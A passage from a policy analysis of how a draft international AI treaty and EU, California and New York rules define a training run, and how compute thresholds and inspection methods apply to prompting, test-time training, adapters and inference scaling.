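| Generated adapter, stored | No, once the hypernetwork exists | New weights join the frozen ones | Doubtful |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three tests classify ordinary fine-tuning as training, and on a natural reading none of them covers a prompt or a saved file. All three also classify test-time training as training, if the weight-change test is applied during the session. Comparing the weights only at the start and end of each day would show no difference, because the server would have deleted every altered copy.

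The tests give the most conflicting results for the stored adapter. A system such as Doc-to-LoRA produces one with forward passes alone, so the backward-pass test does not count this as training. The weight-change test does if "stored weights" includes weights added beside the old ones, and the case is clearer if the operator merges the two. It is harder to decide whether anything was optimized. The system does not search for good values when the customer uploads the document, but someone earlier trained the hypernetwork to output adapters with a low loss, and one could call using such a network a learning method.

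This distinction can be slight. Mazzawi and colleagues computed their fixed prompt patches with a least-squares fit, which plainly optimizes parameters but, like generating an adapter, needs no backward pass. The draft clearly covers making such a patch and only arguably covers generating an adapter, even though a customer might be unable to tell the two apart.

The backward-pass test can also be too broad. Researchers sometimes compute gradients to find out which words in a prompt most affected an answer. This takes a backward pass but changes nothing in the model, so it is training under this test but not under the other two. Prompt tuning is harder to classify. Engineers use gradient descent to find a few input vectors that make a frozen model better at a task, and they can save those vectors and put them in front of every later question. This is training under the backward-pass test but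 not under the weight-change test, and under the optimization test the answer depends on whether an input vector is a parameter.

### "Parameters" and "optimizes"

Scher and colleagues define parameters by their role in specifying how information moves through a network. In a transformer, the keys of earlier tokens help determine which information reaches later ones, so a KV cache could fit that definition. But the definition's examples, weights and biases, suggest a narrower meaning. A court would probably rely on these examples to some extent, since a literal reading would make almost every number in a running model a parameter.

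Fast weights are harder to classify, because the layer uses its fast-weight matrix as it uses stored weights, so the matrix resembles the treaty's listed examples more than a cache does. But linear attention gives the same outputs whether it is computed with the matrix or with a cache. If the treaty covered the matrix but not the cache, two programs that always gave the same answers could have different legal status.

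The draft's definition of training may also miss AI systems that don't use neural networks. Its definition of AI is wide, partly out of concern that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage developers to find something that technically falls outside it. But its definition of parameters mentions only neural networks, so an AI built on some other principle might have no parameters in the treaty's sense, and developing it would not involve a training run. The draft would then have to rely on its restrictions on research.

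"Optimizes" is ambiguous because it can mean running an optimization algorithm or achieving a better result. A delta-rule layer takes a gradient step on its recall error at every token, so it optimizes in the first sense whether or not the answers improve. On that reading, every reply from a model such as Kimi Linear would involve optimizing a matrix, and if the matrix is a parameter, every reply would be a training run. Plain linear attention computes no error, so it optimizes only in a sense so broad that it covers any sequence of additions.

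The theory of in-context learning gives little reason to count prompting as training under the draft's definition. Article II requires a computational process, which rules out the implicit weight updates described by Dherin and colleagues. The attention layers described by von Oswald and colleagues do carry out a gradient step, but it improves a small inner model, while the definition refers to "an AI's parameters". The better reading of the draft would therefore leave prompts out even if someone proved that commercial language models learn from them by gradient descent, unless an inner model became powerful enough to count as an AI itself.

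### How many sessions make a run

Test-time training raises a different problem, because the draft covers it under any reading but does not explain when separate computations add up to a single run. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters that updates all its weights on a customer's text of 100,000 tokens. At six operations per weight per token, one session takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{5} = 4.2 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

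By itself, the session has no legal consequences. It is a training run, but one far below 10²², and the draft allows such runs without a report or approval. If all the sessions of one service count as a single run, the total reaches the monitoring threshold after

$$\frac{10^{22}}{4.2 \times 10^{16}} \approx 240{,}000\ \text{sessions}$$

A service with a million sessions a day would reach that limit in under six hours and pass the post-training limit, which is ten times higher, within two and a half days.

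These figures depend on what the inspector counts and how much of the model each session updates. The rule of six operations leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. In a model with 80 layers and token vectors of 8,192 numbers, including that work would nearly double the compute per session, and about 120,000 sessions would reach the threshold. If the backward pass runs only through the last quarter of the model, as in TTT-E2E, a session takes about half the compute of the original estimate. If the inspector also leaves out the forward pass, which the model needs to read the text anyway, the count falls to about a sixth of the original estimate, and the service could run 1.4 million sessions before reaching the threshold.

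The sessions are arguably separate runs because none of them builds on another. Every customer starts from the same weights, and the server discards the result. In pre-training, by contrast, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If an operator carried the updated weights from one customer to the next, the sessions would be linked in the same way, and it would be hard to argue that all 240,000 were not one run. Merging adapters from many separate tasks into one lasting change, as Wen and colleagues did, is an intermediate case.

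The argument for adding the sessions together is that operators could otherwise split a prohibited run into pieces. A developer might divide 5 × 10²³ operations of fine-tuning into 100 parts of 5 × 10²¹ each to keep every part below the monitoring threshold. If each part continued from the last, an inspector would surely object, but would have no rule in the definition to cite.

Adding up independent sessions would also create a practical problem. Above 10²² operations, the state must report all the training data before the run begins and give the coalition's staff supervised access to it. In test-time training, the data are texts that customers have not yet sent, so no one could report them in advance. The reporting duty would therefore amount to a ban unless the coalition's technical body used its power to grant an exemption.

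### What would happen if prompts counted

The opposite mistake would be to read the definition so widely that it covered ordinary prompts. Assume that a service runs the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10¹² tokens a day. At two operations per weight per token, the daily total is

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 1.4 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The service would pass the monitoring threshold in less than two hours and the post-training limit after about 17 hours. In roughly a week it would use more compute than the draft allows for any run. States would lose the continued use of existing models, which the draft offers as a reason to join.

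This outcome requires two broad readings, that prompts count as training and that together they form a single run. If each prompt were its own run, a 1,000-token prompt would use 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 70 million times less than the monitoring threshold. A treaty that covered prompts could therefore do little damage as long as it never added them together, but its effect would then depend entirely on the meaning of "run", which the draft leaves open.

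### Higher limits in other proposals

The size of these problems depends on a treaty's thresholds, and the draft's are unusually low. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set compute limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table's last column shows how long the service with 10¹² tokens a day would take to reach the prohibition if its prompts counted as one training run.

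| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Time for prompts to reach the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | 17 hours, under the post-training limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No such threshold | 71 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 20 years |

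Test-time training follows the same pattern. A service would need about 24 billion of the 100,000-token sessions to reach a prohibition at 10²⁷, compared with 2.4 million to reach the draft's limit for post-training. A vague definition is therefore much less likely to disrupt an ordinary service under the higher limits, but those limits would also let developers legally train far more capable models.

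Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, also propose limits on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would regulate anything above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's thresholds are 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. Such limits can apply to hardware without anyone deciding whether it is training a model. The example service averages about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so if it ran in one place, it would need permission under both proposals but would not be prohibited under either.

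Miotti and colleagues use no fixed number of operations for changes to an existing model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a modification needs a licence if it increases the model's capabilities. That rule would treat an adapter from a hypernetwork the same as one from fine-tuning if both made the model equally capable. It would also require measuring capability after every modification, which could be impractical if the system generates an adapter for each document.

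### The European rules

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify models whose providers have extra duties, not to prohibit large training runs. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may try to rebut the presumption.

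Under Recital 111 of the act, the total includes computation for pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data and anything else meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". This test depends on purpose and timing, not on weights or backward passes. Generating synthetic data takes only forward passes. If a developer used a 70-billion-parameter model to write 10¹² tokens of private training data for a new model, the 1.4 × 10²³ operations would count towards the new model's total, but they would not count towards any model's total if the tokens were answers to customers.

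In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives two definitions of training compute. For models without systemic risk, it counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is close to a weight-change test. The Commission uses this narrower total to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations. For systemic risk, providers should as a general rule count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

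The broader count has exceptions. Providers may leave out evaluations, the recomputation of activations to save memory, and failed experiments that only informed the engineers. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers in reinforcement learning. They can estimate the rest at six operations per weight per token if the model is large relative to the length of its input. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

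Three of the six cases are fairly clear. Fine-tuning by the provider counts, but a customer's few-shot prompt and an assistant's saved notes do not, because they come after deployment and update no parameters. Fast weights also should not count while the model is serving customers. During pre-training, the layer's operations are part of the forward pass and count in any case.

The recital and the guidelines are in tension over test-time training whose updates are discarded. The recital's words "prior to deployment" suggest that updates made while answering a customer don't count. But the Commission wants providers to include any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It also regards later development by the same provider as part of the model's lifecycle, even after release, and tells providers to monitor their compute throughout that lifecycle.

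Suppose that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. If sessions counted as training, about 24 million of them would add the missing 10²⁴, which a service with a million sessions a day would reach in a little over three weeks. The model would then fall under the presumption of systemic risk, although its stored weights would not have changed since its release. This makes counting sessions hard to defend, because the law uses compute as an indicator of what a model can do. A more sensible reading would count later fine-tuning that the provider puts into a new release and ignore changes to temporary copies. The missing 10²⁴ is also smaller than the error that the Commission allows in the original estimate.

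If a provider uses a hypernetwork to generate adapters that improve a model before release, the computation that generates them enhances the model's capabilities and should count. The provider might argue that training the hypernetwork falls under the exception for auxiliary models, as training a reward model does. The comparison is weak because a reward model only grades answers, whereas a hypernetwork's output becomes part of the finished model. However, the Commission gives examples of auxiliary models but no definition, so the provider can still make the argument. A customer who generates an adapter after release is modifying someone else's model, which the Commission covers in separate rules.

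### California and New York

American compute thresholds are higher still. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier models signed in September 2025, explicitly includes it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model.

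The borderline cases depend mostly on the phrase "material modification." A prompt or a saved note does not modify the model. An adapter that the developer stores and ships with the model probably does, however the developer produced it, and the dispute would be about whether the change is material. For updates that last one session, a developer could say that they do not materially modify the model, since the next customer gets the original. At 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per session, reaching 10²⁶ would take 2.4 billion sessions, so the question may seldom arise.

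New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure of 10²⁶. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a frontier model. Under the European guidelines, a provider may leave out the compute used to train the parent model, so a capable distilled model can have a low total. New York's original bill addressed this by considering the model's origin and the cost of the distillation. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

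SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, has the clearest mechanism-based wording. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. The definition doesn't mention gradients, optimization or how long the change lasts, so test-time training would meet it even if the server discarded the adjusted weights a minute later. A prompt would not meet it, because it exposes the model to new data without adjusting any weights. An adapter made from a customer's document would meet it once the operator merged the adapter into the model. If the adapter stayed separate, its status would be arguable, even though the model computes the same answers either way.

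## What drafters and inspectors could rely on

Better wording could settle most of the disputed cases in advance, but it cannot make a computation observable. Drafters also have to consider what an inspector in a data centre could check.

### Keep the weight test and exclude prompting

The smallest fix to the draft treaty would be to add a sentence to its definition of a training run, saying that a process that leaves a model's stored weights unchanged, such as prompting, is not training. Scher and colleagues already use similar wording in another definition. Repeating it here would end the argument about whether the omission was deliberate.

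The exclusion would hold whatever researchers discover about in-context learning. Engineers could apply it by comparing the model's weights before and after use, without relying on any theory of learning.

Drafters would still have to say which numbers count as stored weights. They could include the numbers a model has before a session begins, plus anything the operator adds to them and keeps. This definition would exclude the KV cache and fast-weight matrices but include adapters, merged or not. Test-time training changes a temporary copy of the original numbers, so the definition would need an exemption for copies the operator deletes after the session. Inspectors would have to verify the deletion separately.

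A more serious drawback is that prompting stays excluded even if it becomes effective enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at some critical test, and they want the treaty's technical staff to watch for this.

### Regulate stored state

A treaty could instead cover any stored state that changes a system's behaviour from one session to the next. Suppose two agents improve equally from written feedback, one by training an adapter on it and the other by saving it in a text file. This rule would cover both agents, whereas a test based on weight changes would cover only the first. Inspectors could also look for the stored state, since it has to be kept somewhere.

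But almost every useful service keeps such state, so the rule would cover customer notes, saved caches and any database that an assistant consults. It would cover a shop raising the price of a kettle in its catalogue, because that would change the behaviour of the shop's assistant in later conversations.

A compute threshold would not separate the harmless cases from the others. Writing a note takes almost no computation, and generating an adapter can take less than a second, so a threshold high enough to exempt the note would probably exempt the adapter too. A size threshold would not work either, because an adapter can be smaller than a product catalogue. Inspectors might have to read the stored material to judge its effect, and much of it would be customers' private data.

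A narrower rule might cover state only if the operator applies it to all users and it improves the system's general ability. This would exclude customer notes and price lists, but somebody would have to test the system's ability after each change. Neither this rule nor the broader one would cover test-time training if the operator deletes the updates.

### Count all the computation behind a retained model

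Another approach is to count all the computation that contributed to a model the operator keeps, whatever the mechanism. This would include computation spent on gradient steps, random searches, hypernetworks and synthetic data. It would exclude sessions whose results are discarded, so a service that used test-time training would not cross a threshold just because it was busy. The European Commission's broader count already comes close to this for models that a provider has not yet released.

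Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes a process in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that shows why such a count might matter. In this process, a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a successor to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. For each move, a search consulted the network thousands of times, and the network was then trained to predict the move the search had chosen. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level even without the search. A count limited to weight updates would leave out all the computation in the search. Ord notes that the EU's rules do include such computation, though he is unsure that the process would work for language models.

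The first difficulty is deciding how much computation to attribute to each model. Suppose a developer uses 10²² operations to train a hypernetwork, which then produces 1,000 adapters. Attributing the whole amount to every adapter would count the same work 1,000 times. Dividing it equally would assign 10¹⁹ operations to each, and that figure would fall whenever the developer made more adapters.

The total can also grow after the computation is done. If a company answers customers in January and trains a new model on those answers in June, the compute used for inference in January becomes training compute in June. The draft requires approval before a run begins, which is hard to apply to a total that can grow later. Inspectors would need reliable records of where the training data came from, because a chip performs the same operations whether or not somebody later trains on the output.

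According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, the most technically detailed defence of cumulative thresholds under the EU's AI Act covers only training and leaves enforcement for inference as an open problem. Triggers based on measured capability would avoid the need to keep a running total of compute, but capability would be measured only after the training that the treaty is meant to prevent.

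### Let a technical body revise the definition

A definition written in 2025 is unlikely to fit every later system, and the draft provides for changes. The Coalition Technical Body, its expert staff, can propose changes to the technical definitions needed to carry out several articles, including the one that limits training. The Executive Council supervises this body. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto a change. Fundamental revisions of an article's purpose need a formal amendment, which takes effect once all council members agree.

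Under this procedure, clarifying that stored adapters count as parameters looks like a technical change. Extending the definition to prompts looks more like a fundamental revision, because an article about creating models would become one about using them. The draft doesn't specify who decides whether a proposed change is technical or fundamental.

If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of a training run. These emergency changes last thirty days unless the council approves them for longer.

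That omission could matter if engineers found a way to improve models that fell outside the definition. Lowering the compute threshold would not help, because the threshold applies only to training runs. The head of the technical body could restrict further research on the technique at once, but bringing its use under the training limits would have to wait for the ordinary procedure.

Drafters could add the definition to the emergency list. One official could then reclassify an ordinary service as an unapproved training run overnight, so drafters might want to protect services that are already running. Even the ordinary procedure makes the law less predictable for companies, which could invest in a system that is legal now but later counts as training. It also lets either power block a change that would hurt its own industry.

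These drawbacks are real, but a fixed definition would be worse if changes in the technology made it outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. The Convention's approach suits a definition of training better. If the treaty itself clearly excluded prompts and left adapters and temporary copies to the technical body, it would protect ordinary use and allow the rules for harder cases to be revised.

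### What an inspector could find

Even with a precise definition, inspectors must still find out whether the activity took place. The evidence differs greatly between kinds of update.

| Kind of update | Evidence while the system runs | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit weight update | None beyond an ordinary forward pass | None |
| Fast-weight matrix | A matrix in memory that changes with every token | None, unless the operator saves it |
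| Test-time training, then discarded | A backward pass and an altered copy of some weights | Only logs, if the operator keeps them |
| Generated adapter | A forward pass through a hypernetwork | A file |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | A long series of training steps | New weights |

The hardware never computes an implicit weight update, so no sensor, log or memory snapshot could record one. To restrict such updates, a treaty would in practice have to restrict prompts.

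The computation that produces a stored adapter looks like inference, but its result is a file, so inspectors would learn more from checking which files a server loads than from watching its chips. If the operator had merged the adapter into the model, the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed could reveal the merge, because the weights would no longer match the declared ones.

Test-time training is the opposite case, because the evidence is a computation that may leave no result. A sensor that records the chips' power draw might detect the backward pass, but researchers would have to test it on such short updates, because a sensor that detects conventional training runs might still miss them.

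Inspectors could also have operators declare their workloads, and then rerun a sample. With the same weights, inputs and updates, the outputs should match apart from small rounding differences. Koopmanschap and Barten found this method in three of the eight proposals they compared. It can check any kind of declared update, but only if the operator keeps customers' texts long enough for the rerun.

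Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known sites to keep working even if dangerous training comes to need much less computation, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can shut down the whole site as a last resort. Hidden sites become harder to find as the required computation falls. The draft relies on the same last resort, since chips must stay off if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what they are doing. A company could therefore lose the use of its chips because of a legal update that inspectors could not classify.

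### Traffic between chips

Another tool in the draft uses a physical difference between training and inference. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, they must combine their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. If the model has 70 billion weights and the gradient for each weight takes two bytes, each copy has about 140 gigabytes to share at every step.

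Sending that much data would take about 45 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the rate above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Ordinary training may require the exchange every second or so. A group of chips answering customers has nothing comparable to send to other groups, since a reply of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes. Slow cables between groups would therefore make large training runs impractical but leave inference usable. Chips that hold parts of the same copy of the model still need fast links to each other for both training and inference.

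Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on the speed or delay of these connections. Scher and colleagues say that training needs much more bandwidth than inference "using the algorithms of 2025", but they don't claim that this will always be true. Their draft also restricts research on distributed training methods, since such research could weaken the assumption.

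Small updates at test time probably already lack the property. When a server adapts a model to one customer's text, the gradients come only from that text and other groups of chips don't need them, so the backward pass adds traffic only within the group that serves the customer. The query-only method of Bansal and colleagues also changes only a fraction of the weights. This conclusion is an inference from how the methods work, not a measurement.

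If so, a bandwidth limit would allow test-time training, as it allows inference, even though the draft's definition calls it training. That works if the drafters want to permit updates that last one session, but inspectors will need another tool if the drafters want to count those updates as training. The same applies to generating an adapter, although training the hypernetwork that generates it may require heavy gradient exchange, which the limit would obstruct.

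### When capability comes from inference

Some critics think the line between training and inference is the wrong thing to defend. Reasoning models can write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so an operator can often get better answers by using more computation on each question, without changing any weights. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that scaling up inference "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating by training compute. Caparelli Piochi also criticises training-centred governance in *The Inference Gap*. *Beyond Training* reports that none of the existing threshold regimes it examined attaches a duty to inference.

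In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more computation per answer. A regulator could not easily account for this by adding inference to the total, because one user's question may take a thousand times more computation than another's on the same model, and a threshold is supposed to sort models before anyone knows how people will use them.

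The most direct reply is Ruiloba Portilla (2026), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that does not necessarily represent the institute's views. It uses public benchmark results to compare models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens of output, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts give about 1.2.

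Neither figure refutes Ord's example. Three such trades, from 10²⁷ down to 10²⁴, would require between 3,000 and 16,000 times more inference, and he assumed 10,000. The disagreement is over whether the gains from extra inference continue that far, and Ruiloba Portilla found that they did not. Scores levelled off in every period studied, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. If so, a limit on training would also limit what extra inference could achieve.

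However, the ceiling is not fixed, since on some benchmarks newer models kept improving over longer outputs before levelling off. The data are also limited. They come mostly from science, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the training compute of closed models is an estimate, and the analysis does not cover systems that generate many answers and select the best. The analysis is reasonable evidence that thresholds are still informative, but it is a weak basis for deciding how much safety margin they need.

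Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about the cycle of reasoning and retraining that AlphaGo Zero used. The cost of running a standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, so synthetic training data is becoming much cheaper to produce. We cannot tell from these figures whether companies have built such a cycle for language models. If they have, counting the computation behind each retained model would address it better than counting weight updates alone.

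By October 2025 Ord had softened his position. He wrote that inference complicates thresholds but does not necessarily justify abandoning them, since the most capable models will probably still take a lot of computation to train. He suggested that regulators might set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated. *Beyond Training* also accepts thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, but not as a way to govern them after training.

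A first screen is enough for a law that decides which companies must file reports, but it is less adequate for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous systems from existing at all, especially one that lets people keep running models that predate it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but negotiators would have to reassess that for the models available when they signed. Companies already monitor their users for signs of biological weapons work, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough that monitoring is or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models.

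Ord adds that operators can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, which makes it harder for governments to follow.
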